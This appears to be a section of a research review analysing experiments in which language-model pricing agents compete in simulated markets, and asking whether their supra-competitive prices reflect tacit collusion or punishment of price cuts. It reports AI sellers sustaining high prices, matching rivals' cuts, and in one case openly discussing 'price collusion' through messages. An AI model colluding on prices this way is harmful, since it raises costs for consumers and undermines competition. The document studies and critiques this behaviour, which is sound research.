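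Plans written under prompt P1 generally contain more about holding price levels and reacting to the competitor, while those written under P2 contain more about exploring and undercutting. The cluster that leans most toward P1 is labeled "Maintain pricing within profitable range", and the one that leans most toward P2 is labeled "Continue undercutting competitor's price". Much of this difference follows the wording of the prompts, since only P2 mentions pricing below the competitor.

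Some of what the sellers wrote has nothing to do with pricing. The cluster with the second-strongest lean toward P1 is about reducing production costs, which a seller cannot do in this market. In period 286, one P1 seller was still planning to "Coordinate with the production team". Sentences like this read as general business advice, so some lines of a plan may not reflect the seller's motives.

The cluster closest to price wars is "Avoid aggressive pricing; impacts profits". Of the ten sentences nearest its centre, only two mention a price war. In most of the other warnings against low prices, the reason given is that deep cuts do not raise profit enough or that they make the product seem less valuable. A seller that believes either claim will avoid deep cuts whatever it expects from its rival, so high prices that rest on that belief would not be tacit collusion.

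Fish and colleagues repeated the implantation with four sentences from the undercutting cluster, two from each prompt. One contains the phrase "Test marginal undercutting of competitor's pricing in the next few rounds". The average fell by 0.038 over 4,032 new prices. The table gives both sets of results, and its last row and last column are calculated from the published averages.

| Sentence placed in the plans | P1 runs | P2 runs | All runs | Size relative to the monopoly markup |
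|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 | 4.2% |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 | 4.1% |
| Difference between the two | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 8.3% |

### How much the experiment explains

Implantation adds a sentence and deletes the seller's old plan and all its insights, and the deletion alone could change the price. In a prompt that Fish and colleagues print from period 2 of a similar run, the seller planned to start with a "loss leader" price of about $1.50 and raise it gradually. Without that plan, the seller might charge more regardless of what text replaced it.

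Fish and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but answer that the same procedure moved prices in the opposite direction when the sentences were about undercutting. Both experiments deleted the same files in the same periods, so the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the new text. This shows that the text in GPT-4's plans file affects its prices, but not how much of the 0.039 increase comes from the price-war sentence and how much from the deletion. A neutral sentence would have provided a baseline, but they report no such test.

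The missing baseline also affects how to interpret the gap between P1 and P2. Fish and colleagues take the smaller increase in P1 runs as a sign that P1 sellers were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans did not mention them. However, P1 sellers also cut their prices more when the new text was about undercutting, and the total distance between the two results is similar for both prompts, 0.070 and 0.083. Sellers with either prompt seem to have responded about equally to the new text, but both results are lower in P1 runs, by 0.038 and 0.025. That could happen if the old P1 files had been keeping prices up, the old P2 files had been keeping them down, and the deletion removed both influences. In that case, what the sellers wrote would still have affected their prices, but the relevant text need not have been about price wars.

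All three price-war sentences advise against large price drops or constant undercutting and give the danger of a price war as the reason. GPT-4 may have followed the advice and ignored the reason. Implanting "Avoid drastic price drops" on its own would help separate the two effects. Without that comparison, the evidence that plans influence prices is much stronger than the evidence that fear of retaliation does.

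The effect is also small compared with the high prices it is supposed to explain. P2 sellers ended about 0.216 above the Bertrand–Nash price, and an increase of 0.058 is roughly a quarter of that gap. P1 sellers ended higher still, and their increase of 0.020 is less than a tenth of their gap. These fractions don't measure how much price-war concerns contributed to the original prices, because the experiment added concern where there was usually none in writing. A more direct test would be to delete the price-war sentences from plans that contained them and see whether prices fell. Because so few plans contained them, the concern could explain only a small part of the high prices, unless it is present without appearing in the text. Fish and colleagues suggest that it is, at least for P1 sellers, but their evidence is the gap between P1 and P2, which could also have the other explanation given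 above.

The result is also limited to periods 2 to 13, when the market record is short and many sellers are still searching for a price. By period 250 a seller has 100 periods of prices and profits to draw on, so a single sentence may have less effect on its price. Each reset also yields only one price, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted once the seller rewrote its plans.

### Writing about price wars and acting on it

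Later experiments give more reason not to infer a seller's behaviour from how often it mentions price wars. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), another team repeated the count with DeepSeek, and P1 again supplied slightly more than half of the price-war sentences. The pattern does not hold across models, however. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) searched the plans and insights of inexpensive models from four companies, competing in four-firm markets. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53 percent of cases and Claude sellers in 4 percent, yet all-Claude markets were far more profitable than all-DeepSeek markets. Sellers may write about price wars because they are in one, and Lee treats the text only as a description of the market.

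In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) compared what sellers wrote with how they reacted when the researchers forced a rival to cut its price. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46 percent of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16 percent of those from open-weight models, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

They also did the reverse of implantation, keeping the plans and changing the goal. They took a GPT-5.2 run in which both firms had settled at about 1.81 and a seller's plan was to match any price cut. With the original long-run goal, the seller fully matched a forced 10 percent cut by its rival. With the same plans, insights and price record, but a goal that counted only the current period's profit, it lowered its price by only 40 percent as much as the rival had, which is about what a firm choosing its best price for the current period would have done. The altered version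 covers just four forced cuts in a single run, so the 40 percent figure is rough, but the difference from a full match is large.

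## Whether price cuts were punished

A rival's response to a price cut supports high prices only if it takes away more profit later than the cut brings in now. In the standard market, a one-period cut from the joint-monopoly price of 1.925 to 1.66 raises the seller's profit by 7.42.

The demand formula shows how strong such a reply must be. Suppose the seller returns to 1.925 straight away and the rival lowers its own price for one period. If the rival matches the whole cut, the seller earns 20.0 in that period instead of 33.75, so the cut loses money. If the rival follows only 40 percent of the way, to about 1.82, the seller earns 28.3 and is still ahead by about 2. The seller breaks even if the rival matches a little over half the cut. A weaker reply can also deter if it lasts, because the seller loses profit in every period in which the rival's price is down. The rival's reductions must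 total about 0.15 over all later periods to cancel the gain from the cut.

### The regression

Fish and colleagues looked for such replies in the prices that their GPT-4 sellers actually charged. For each prompt they fitted the equation

pₜ = α + γ · (own price one period earlier) + δ · (rival's price one period earlier) + error,

where α is a separate constant for each firm in each run. The constant absorbs the fact that some pairs settled at higher prices than others, so γ and δ describe movements around a seller's usual level. The data come from periods 101 to 300, when every seller had a full 100 periods of history in its prompt. Fish and colleagues divided these into pairs of consecutive periods that don't overlap, and alternated between the two firms. With 100 pairs in each of 21 runs, they had 2,100 observations per prompt. Standard errors are in brackets.

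| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own previous price (γ) | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |
| Rival's previous price (δ) | 0.103 (0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |
| Share of price variation explained | 21% | 8% |

If the rival charged 10 cents less than usual in the last period, a P1 seller charges about 1 cent less in this one, and a P2 seller charges about a fifth of a cent less. The coefficient on a seller's own price measures how long such a change lasts. A P1 seller that was 10 cents below its usual price is still almost 5 cents below it one period later, while a P2 seller is less than 3 cents below it.

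Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment pattern. Sellers respond to a rival's low price with low prices and to a high price with high ones, and the response fades over several periods. It is stronger and lasts longer with prompt P1, which also led to higher prices and more writing about price wars. They conclude that sellers avoid price cuts partly out of "fear" of retaliation, and that sellers do retaliate when a rival cuts its price.

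The estimates are not very precise, however. The 95 percent interval for the rival's coefficient runs from 0.01 to 0.19 with P1 and includes zero with P2. The difference between the prompts is 0.081, about 1.7 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. When *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the regression with DeepSeek, the response was steeper with P2, so the link between a steeper response and higher prices did not appear there.

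### Is the reply large enough to deter a cut?

Fish and colleagues don't compare the size of the response with the profit from a price cut, but their coefficients and the demand formula are enough for a rough calculation:

1. The cut from 1.925 to 1.66 is 0.265.
2. In the next period, an average P1 rival lowers its price by 0.103 × 0.265 = 0.027.
3. In each later period, 48.4 percent of the reduction remains, so the reductions add up to 0.027 / (1 − 0.484) = 0.053.
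4. Near the monopoly price, each cent off the rival's price costs the seller about 0.49 in profit per period. A total of 0.053 costs it about 2.6.

The seller gains 7.4 from the cut and loses 2.6, so the cut is profitable. The total reduction is about a third of the 0.15 needed to deter it. If both coefficients are at the top of their 95 percent intervals (0.684 and 0.193), the reductions add up to 0.16 and the loss rises to about 8, slightly more than the gain. The data therefore don't rule out deterrence, but it would require both coefficients to be much larger than their best estimates.

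The reply matters even less with P2. Those sellers ended at a price of about 1.69. At that price, the most profitable one-period cut gains a seller about 1.6, and the average reply costs it about 0.2.

The calculation is linear, so it assumes that a rival responds to a large cut in the same proportion as to a small one. A seller might instead ignore changes of a few cents and respond strongly to a cut of 26. The calculation also uses an average over all P1 sellers, which could hide a few strict punishers among many sellers that hardly respond.

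Finally, the calculation leaves out feedback, because it is based on the seller returning to 1.925 at once and staying there. Adding feedback makes the cut look more profitable. If both prices follow the P1 equation after the cut, the seller's own price also recovers slowly, and the seller earns about 37.7 and 35.4 in the next two periods, compared with 33.75 before the cut.

Sellers may still have kept prices high because they expected rivals to respond to a price cut more harshly than they actually would have. Evidence of that fear would come from the sellers' written plans, but these rarely mention price wars.

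### Why prices can move together without punishment

A seller can have a positive coefficient on its rival's price without intending to punish price cuts. When a rival becomes cheaper, a seller that cares only about current profit should also lower its price, because it now has fewer customers to lose. Tran and Yu calculate that between the two benchmark prices, the price that maximizes current profit moves by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit that the rival's price moves. A seller that chose its best reply to the last price it saw would have a coefficient of about that size. The GPT-4 sellers had a coefficient of 0.103, so they responded less than a seller with no concern for the future would have.

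Prices that drift together can also make δ positive, even if neither seller responds to the other. Two sellers might both start far too high and lower their prices gradually, with some random variation. Each seller's last price is then a rough indication of how far prices have fallen, so the regression gives weight to the rival's price as well as the seller's own. The constant α doesn't prevent this, because it removes differences in level but not a shared trend. Dropping the first 100 periods helps only if the sellers had settled by then.

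Tran and Yu tested the method on sellers with no reason to punish. They used the market and prompt of Fish and colleagues with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, but replaced the long-run goal with one based only on the current period's profit. These sellers priced close to the competitive level, yet their coefficient on the rival's price was 0.21, twice that of GPT-4 with P1. Separating the rival's price cuts from its rises did not isolate punishment either. GPT-5.2 sellers followed cuts more than rises, as a punisher would, but the difference was within sampling error, and sellers with the short-term goal tended to do the same.

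The regression can also miss a real threat of punishment. If the threat works perfectly, no seller cuts its price and prices stay constant, so the data contain no response to a cut that could be measured.

A forced price cut avoids these problems. The experimenter decides when the cut happens, so a shared trend cannot have caused it. The cut can also be as deep as the test requires, even if no seller would have chosen to cut that far. The experimenter can then run a second copy of the market without the cut to see what the rival would have charged.

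### Forced cuts on language-model sellers

Calvano and colleagues introduced this test for Q-learning sellers in 2020, and Tran and Yu adapted it to language models. They stop a running market and copy it, along with both sellers' price records and written files. In the copy, they lower one seller's price by 10 percent for one period, and both versions then continue for six periods. Because a language model's answers are partly random, the two versions use the same random seeds wherever possible. Seeds only approximately reproduce the answers of models that OpenAI hosts, which adds noise to the GPT-5.2 results.

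The outcome measure is how far the rival's price falls in the next period, as a fraction of the cut. A fraction of 1 means the rival fully matched the cut. Tran and Yu count a reply as punishment only if the rival lowers its price by more than would maximize its current profit and the cut does not increase profit for the seller that made it.

As a check that the test can detect punishment, sellers based on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, were instructed to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut by charging the competitive price for a period. The rival lowered its price by 1.72 times the size of the cut, and the seller that made the cut lost about as much profit as it would earn in two periods at the competitive price.

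The table compares the regression with the forced cut for sellers given the P1 prompt, with or without the short-sighted goal. The last column shows the reply that would maximise the rival's current profit.

| Seller | Regression coefficient on rival's price | Reply to a forced 10% cut | Best reply for current profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 1.01 ± 0.11 | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.28 | 0.42 ± 0.13 | 0.40 |
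| gpt-oss-20b | 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 0.11 | 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, current profit only | 0.21 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.40 |

The regression would have identified the wrong model as punishing price cuts. Its largest coefficient was for gpt-oss-120b, which priced near the competitive level and responded to a cut about as much as a short-sighted firm would. Only GPT-5.2 responded more strongly. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b barely reacted to a forced cut, although its coefficient was almost the same as that of GPT-4 with P1.

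GPT-5.2 sellers matched a rival's price cut in full. In the following periods, they still priced below their undisturbed price by 49 to 83 percent of the cut. This agrees with their written plans. Tran and Yu found that 9 of the 16 final plans included a rule to match a rival's lower price, at least within some range. One plan was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Such a rule resembles a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, and it means a price cut wins extra customers for only one period.

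Punishing price cuts did not reliably earn the sellers high profits. In eight runs of 100 periods, only two pairs settled at prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, about 1.81 and 1.87, and earned profits near the monopoly level. A third pair settled at about 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and defended it with matching rules although each firm earned 39 percent less than under competition. Average profit over the eight runs was 14 percent above the competitive level, with an interval from 13 percent below to 41 percent above.

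The punishment may also not make a cut unprofitable, despite the size of the reply. For the pair at 1.81, Tran and Yu calculate that a 10 percent cut would gain 0.18 of one period's competitive profit against a rival that kept its price, break even against one that chose its best current price, and lose 0.24 against one that matched the cut for one period. When they repeated the test on the two successful pairs, the cuts lost 0.28 and 0.41.

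Cuts lost just as much when the sellers had the short-sighted goal and the rival did not match them, so the loss is not good evidence of deterrence. The seller that cut also changed its own later prices, which affected its profit. Tran and Yu therefore base their verdict on the rival's reply rather than the loss. The evidence is also limited because they retested only two pairs, which they chose for their high prices. They did not test GPT-4, so it remains unknown how the original sellers would have responded to a forced cut.

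### High prices that nobody defends

In the same study, some language-model sellers charged high prices without punishing cuts. With a shorter prompt that Tran and Yu wrote themselves, pairs of Qwen3-32B sellers priced almost at the joint-monopoly level and earned 39 percent more than under competition. When one seller was made to cut its price by 10 percent, the rival lowered its own price by 0.43 of that amount, roughly what current profit alone would justify. The seller that cut gained 0.45 of a period's competitive profit, so these sellers had been passing up a profitable cut. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, prices fell to a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Changing the currency unit does not change any equilibrium, so the original price level probably came from the model's habits in choosing numbers.

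Tran and Yu then produced both kinds of seller from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat whatever earned more profit. They trained some sellers against a rival that always copied the seller's last price. These sellers learned to keep prices high, but they never faced a price cut and did not learn to respond to one. Others trained against a rival that often undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent, and most of them learned to match the cuts.

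Tran and Yu then paired the trained sellers with copies of themselves. In both cases, the sellers charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In pairs that had trained against the copying rival, a seller forced to cut its price by 10 percent gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit because the other seller did not respond. In the closely examined pair that had trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller matched the cut, and the seller that cut first lost 0.18 of a period's competitive profit.

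This punishment was unreliable. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs that kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Even in those four, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. The two markets look the same to anyone who sees only prices and profits.

### Can high prices last without threats?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that high prices can arise without threats even when sellers optimise. Economists usually attribute such prices to a failure to optimise.

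Their main model is a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, total demand is fixed, and production costs nothing. Prices run from just above 0 to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, goes first and commits to an algorithm with a "no-regret" guarantee. Whatever prices the rival charges over T periods, the learner's total profit satisfies

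total profit ≥ (profit from the best single fixed price, chosen in hindsight) − r(T),

where r(T) becomes negligible relative to T as the number of periods grows. The other seller, the optimizer, then picks whatever pricing policy earns it a good profit against that algorithm. It may use a policy as simple as drawing each price at random from a fixed distribution. Such a policy takes no account of what the learner does, so it can't contain a threat.

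Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if the optimizer earns at least as much as it would from random pricing, average prices stay at a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers share in the profit. They prove this only for a small fraction, but their numerical evidence suggests the fraction is at least 2/e, about 0.74.

An example calculated from their model shows how this can happen. The optimizer draws its prices so that the chance of a price above x is 1/(e·x), for any x between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, which means it charges the top price of 1 in about 37 percent of periods. If the learner charges x, it sells whenever the optimizer is more expensive, and earns x · 1/(e·x) = 1/e on average. Every price in the range is equally good for the learner, so a slight adjustment to the distribution is enough to make a price just below 1 the best. Once the learner settles there,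 it sells in the 37 percent of periods when the optimizer charges 1. The optimizer sells in the rest, at an average price of about 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 per period, so together they make about 74 percent of the monopoly profit.

The learner has no reason to cut its price, since it already charges the price that earns the most against this rival. The optimizer may not have a better option either. Suppose the learner uses a stricter kind of algorithm, one that also could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. Then there is a fixed price distribution for the optimizer that makes the pair a Nash equilibrium, so neither firm can earn more by switching to any other algorithm.

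The learner's adaptation could deter price cuts as a threat would. If the optimizer started charging low prices all the time, the learner would eventually find that it too earned more at lower prices, and the optimizer would lose. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues do not count this as a threat, because the algorithm only pursues its own profit and contains no rule to punish anyone. Tran and Yu instead define enforcement by its effect, as any reply that is stronger than a non-punishing rival's and makes the cut unprofitable, whatever rule produced it. But a learner that averages over a long history would hardly react to a single low price, so a test that forces a one-period cut would probably detect no punishment in this market, even though prices are high and neither seller is making a mistake.

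Given the theorem, we can't conclude from the GPT-4 data that threats of punishment keep prices high just because the sellers are competent and their prices are high. We also can't conclude that prices will collapse just because a seller responds weakly to a price cut.

This result does not explain the GPT-4 prices, because it requires one seller to commit first and the other to choose its policy in response, whereas the GPT-4 sellers started together with the same instructions. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 has a no-regret guarantee either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret methods in the simple market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. This agrees with what Nisan and Zerah found for two of these methods in the logit market.

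The GPT-4 sellers also seem to have passed up profits that the sellers in the theorem would have taken. If the rival had made the average P1 reply, a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level would have gained almost 5 overall, about 14 percent of one period's profit. This suggests that the GPT-4 sellers either did not discover that a cut would be profitable or overestimated how strongly the rival would reply.

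Language models can also keep prices high in the kind of market that the theorem describes, where products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports this result for sellers modelled on those of Fish and colleagues. In that market, a tiny cut from a shared price nearly doubles a seller's profit, so the incentive to undercut is much stronger than with differentiated products. The sellers often wrote in their reasoning that high prices were profitable, but that does not show what would have happened to a seller that undercut the others.

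## The same experiment with other models

The GPT-4 experiment tested only one model, from 2023, so its results may not hold for others. Since 2025, several teams have run similar experiments with other models as sellers, and most used the same logit market and the P1 instruction. Some teams again found prices well above the competitive level, while others found that prices fell to it.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2

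Repeating the original experiment for every new model is expensive and slow. With two sellers and 300 periods, 21 runs take 12,600 requests for each prompt, and the periods of a run have to be run in order because each price depends on the last. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) therefore built a smaller version in *EconEvals* to compare Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models. The group included all three researchers who ran the GPT-4 experiment.

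They call it a litmus test, a task with two conflicting aims and no single right answer, used to show which aim a model's choices favor. Each model gets three scores. The litmus score measures how collusive its prices are when it plays both sellers. The competency score measures how well it finds the most profitable price when it is the only seller. The reliability score is 1 − σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the litmus score across runs.

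The competency and reliability scores help interpret the litmus score. High prices may be mistakes if competency is low, and the average may not describe any actual run if reliability is low. Low reliability appeared in another test in the same paper, in which a model balances a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers. Claude 4.1 Opus was highly competent at the task, but its reliability was only 0.65, with every run scoring either below 0.4 or above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

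Fish and colleagues describe the pricing results in *EconEvals* as small in scale and preliminary. They found that newer models from the same company tended to be more reliable, meaning that repeated runs of the pricing game came out more alike. We can't infer from this whether newer models charge more, because a model can reliably set either competitive or collusive prices.

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the consultancy Keystone directly challenged the GPT-4 result in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*. Bagaria, Wai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. They kept the demand formula, the P1 instruction, the 100-period price record and the two written files, but extended each run from 300 periods to 3,000 and ran eight duopolies with each model.

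The o3-mini and GPT-4o sellers both tried a range of prices, then lowered them and settled at the Bertrand–Nash level. The o3-mini sellers got there within 500 to 700 periods. GPT-4o took longer, and some of its runs had not reached the competitive price after 3,000 periods. Bagaria and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are less likely to keep prices high. They suggest that a "smarter" model reacts faster to its rival and so reaches the competitive price sooner.

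Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that eight runs per model is a small sample, and they show the prices only in charts. Timing matters more for the comparison with GPT-4. If o3-mini's sellers needed at least 500 periods to reach the competitive price, they were probably still charging more than that at period 300, when the GPT-4 runs ended. An experiment stopped there might have found prices above the competitive level for o3-mini too. Bagaria and colleagues also note that in real markets where firms change their prices only occasionally, customers could pay too much for a long time before competition brings prices down.

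The next test weakened the idea that smarter models compete harder. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the P1 duopoly 21 times with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than o3-mini, at "high" reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79. The average profit per firm was 27.19 and the median was 29.19, which gives a Δ of about 0.43 on the mean and 0.60 on the median.

These profits are lower than the average price suggests. Two firms that both charged 1.79 in every period would each earn about 32.5, for a Δ of 0.89. The shortfall must come from firms that charged different prices from their rivals, or from runs that ended far from the average. In one such run, Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 pair ended at 2.56. Average profit in their eight shorter runs corresponds to a Δ of about 0.27, but the margin of error extends from about −0.25 to 0.80. The results of the two tests are compatible, and the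 larger test is better evidence that GPT-5.2 sellers earn more than competitive profits on average.

### Prompts in English and Portuguese

In April 2026, Neves and Bussmann, two economists at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, published *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, which tests whether the language of the prompt matters. They adapted the program of Han, Wu and Xiao instead of using the logit market. In Han, Wu and Xiao's market, the Bertrand–Nash price is 6 and the joint-monopoly price is 8.

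The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the same prompt in English and in Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, which received it only in Portuguese. Sabiá-3 is a model that the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained further on Brazilian material. In some runs, the prompt also included the sentence "You are encouraged to actively explore your price to obtain more profit." In others, the prompt included this sentence and the sellers could also exchange messages.

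The table gives each firm's median price, followed by Δ. Δ is calculated from the published average profits, using this market's competitive profit of 3,200 and monopoly profit of 3,600.

| Model and language | No encouragement | Encouraged to explore | Encouraged, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 6.80 and 6.20; Δ −0.06 | 7.30 and 7.30; Δ 0.43 | 6.79 and 6.82; Δ −0.29 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 and 7.00; Δ 0.74 | 8.30 and 8.30; Δ 0.89 | 4.95 and 5.44; Δ −1.18 |
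| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.49 and 7.36; Δ 0.56 | 7.01 and 8.90; Δ 0.28 | 7.02 and 7.21; Δ −0.25 |

Without messages, every median price is above the competitive level, which Neves and Bussmann interpret as tacit collusion. The evidence from profits is less clear. Gemini sellers with the English prompt and no encouragement charged more than the competitive price in 68 percent of rounds, yet earned slightly less than competitive firms would. Their prices varied so much that the losses from badly chosen prices outweighed the gains from high ones.

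The behavior of the encouraged Sabiá-3 sellers looks even less like collusion. One firm settled near 7.01 and the other near 8.90, well above the monopoly price. The higher-priced firm earned about 2,208 per round and its rival twice as much. By the demand formula, the higher-priced firm could have earned about 3,600 by charging 6.25, so its price was a mistake that benefited its rival. Neves and Bussmann also think the model misjudged demand, and they consider the pattern typical of Sabiá-3.

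Messages lowered profits in all three cases. Han and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, where prices rose to nearly 8 once the firms could talk. By round 17 of the English run, one Gemini seller had asked about "price collusion" and the two were discussing joint increases of 5 to 10 cents, but their profits still averaged less than competitive firms would earn. According to the paper's text, Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when the sellers could communicate, but its figures show the reverse, with Portuguese prices below the competitive level.

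With the same model and the same instructions, Δ was −0.06 in English and 0.74 in Portuguese. Neves and Bussmann present only one run for each setting, which they chose as representative, and they acknowledge that repeated runs take different courses. Two runs of the same prompt might therefore differ as much as the English and Portuguese runs do. Their results are a good reason to test the effect of language with more runs, but they do not yet establish it.

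### A full repetition with DeepSeek-V3.1

The closest repetition of the original design is Abdullah Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (September 2026). Garra kept the market, the prompts, the files, the three currency scales and the 21 runs of 300 periods for each of P1 and P2. He changed only the model, because GPT-4 was too expensive. He considered five cheaper models and chose DeepSeek-V3.1 after it had priced acceptably as a single seller, a test that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, failed. The whole project, including further experiments on regulation, cost about $100.

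P1 again led to higher prices and profits than P2, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Prices were lower than with GPT-4, though. With P1, 76 percent of runs ended above the Bertrand–Nash price, and one run (about 5 percent) ended above the joint-monopoly price. With P2, 29 percent of runs ended above the Bertrand–Nash price and the average price was below it, whereas GPT-4 sellers had charged more than the Bertrand–Nash price with both prompts.

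In Garra's seven runs per prompt at the smallest currency scale, the average price was 1.730 with P1 and 1.398 with P2. He reports a "Δ" of 0.57 for P1 and −0.17 for P2, but he calculates it from prices, so it is the price index described earlier, not the profit gain. If every firm had charged the P1 average in every period, the profit gain would have been about 0.78.

These seven P1 runs probably make DeepSeek look more collusive than it was overall. All seven ended above the competitive price, which implies that only 9 of the 14 P1 runs at the other two scales did. The difference between scales could be chance, and Garra's test found no significant effect of the currency unit. Still, the 76 percent figure is the better summary because it uses all 21 runs.

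#### What the DeepSeek sellers wrote

The DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 1,610 sentences, compared with 239 for the GPT-4 sellers. They seem to have written longer plans, which would explain part of the difference. In a later experiment with the same DeepSeek model, a run produced about twice as many sentences as a GPT-4 run.

Garra sorted the 1,610 sentences by whether they were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war or to starting one, using the original study's method with a different embedding model. P1 sellers wrote 73.5 percent of the sentences closer to avoiding a price war, and P2 sellers wrote 69.7 percent of those closer to starting one. The published shares imply that about 860 of the sentences, just over half, were closer to avoidance, compared with 92 percent in the GPT-4 data.

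According to Garra, many of the DeepSeek sentences in the second group discuss how to respond if a rival becomes aggressive, so they don't show that hundreds of plans called for a price war. Such discussion is closer to a threat of punishment than anything common in the GPT-4 plans, but it appeared mostly with P2, where prices were low. A seller may well write about aggressive responses because it is already facing low prices.

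The rest of the plans differ between the prompts much as they did with GPT-4. The group of sentences most typical of P1 is about cooperative pricing and stability, and is almost nine times as common with P1 as with P2. The groups most typical of P2 are about testing prices and keeping sales volume up. Garra could not afford to repeat the implantation experiment, so there is no evidence that what the DeepSeek sellers wrote affected what they charged.

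#### How they responded to the rival's price

When one DeepSeek seller charged a high price, the other usually did too, and the same was true of low prices. The original study's regression, which predicts a seller's price from both sellers' previous prices, measures how closely they followed each other. Standard errors for the coefficient on the rival's previous price are in brackets.

| Model and prompt | Own previous price | Rival's previous price |
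|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 (0.046) |
| GPT-4, P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 (0.013) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 (0.034) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 (0.040) |

Sellers initially respond only slightly to a rival's price in every row, but DeepSeek's price changes last much longer. With P1, about half of a change remains eight periods later. If the rival permanently cut its price by 10 cents, a DeepSeek seller would eventually cut its own by more than 9 cents with either prompt, while a GPT-4 seller with P1 would cut its own by about 2 cents.

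Such persistent responses could deter price cuts. For GPT-4 with P1, the rival's reductions after a one-period cut from the monopoly price added up to about a third of the 0.15 needed to make the cut unprofitable. The same rough calculation for DeepSeek gives about 0.25 with both prompts, which is more than enough. This estimate is fragile, because a slightly lower coefficient on a seller's own price would bring the P1 total below 0.15. More importantly, the total is the same for both prompts, so the strength of a seller's response to its rival does not explain why P1 sellers charged high prices and P2 sellers did not.

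The coefficients may not measure punishment. Prices often stopped moving by about period 150, so Garra repeated the regression for periods 2 to 150, when the sellers were still adjusting. The coefficient on the rival's price rose to 0.33 with P1 and 0.53 with P2. Both values are close to the roughly 0.4 expected of a firm that cares only about current profit. A shared drift in prices could also have raised the coefficient. Nobody has tested DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers with a forced price cut, a test that could distinguish these explanations.

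### The results side by side

The table gives the price index and Δ, both of which can be compared across the two markets. Most of these values are calculated from published averages. The Gemini and Sabiá-3 rows show the runs without encouragement or messages.

| Model | Study | Runs and length | Prompt | Price index | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Fish and colleagues | 21 per prompt, 300 periods | P1 and P2 | 0.48 with P2, higher with P1 | Above 0 with both |
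| GPT-4o | Bagaria and colleagues | 8, 3,000 periods | P1 | Near 0, but some runs did not converge | Near 0 where prices converged |
| o3-mini | Bagaria and colleagues | 8, 3,000 periods | P1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | Fish and colleagues | 21, 300 periods | P1 | 0.70 | 0.43 (mean), 0.60 (median) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Neves and Bussmann | 1 shown per language, 400 rounds | Own, English | 0.25 | −0.06 |
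| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Neves and Bussmann | 1 shown per language, 400 rounds | Own, Portuguese | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Sabiá-3 | Neves and Bussmann | 1 shown, 400 rounds | Own, Portuguese | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Garra | 21, index from 7 of them, 300 periods | P1 | 0.57 | Up to about 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Garra | 21, index from 7 of them, 300 periods | P2 | −0.17 | Below 0 |

### What could explain the spread

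GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all received the P1 instruction, so the prompt can't explain why their prices ranged from the competitive level to well over halfway to the monopoly price. Within one model, however, the prompt can have a very large effect. Switching DeepSeek from P1 to P2 lowered the average price by 0.33, almost three quarters of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices.

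Even a short addition to the prompt may affect prices. In a further experiment, Garra told the sellers that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The average P1 price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, the P2 price rose slightly, and the gap between the prompts was no longer statistically significant. With only seven runs per prompt, the sizes of these changes are uncertain, and six of the seven P1 runs still ended above the competitive price. Garra also reports that price-war sentences fell from 1,610 to 503, but the first count seems to come from 42 runs and the second from 14, in which case the rate per run barely changed.

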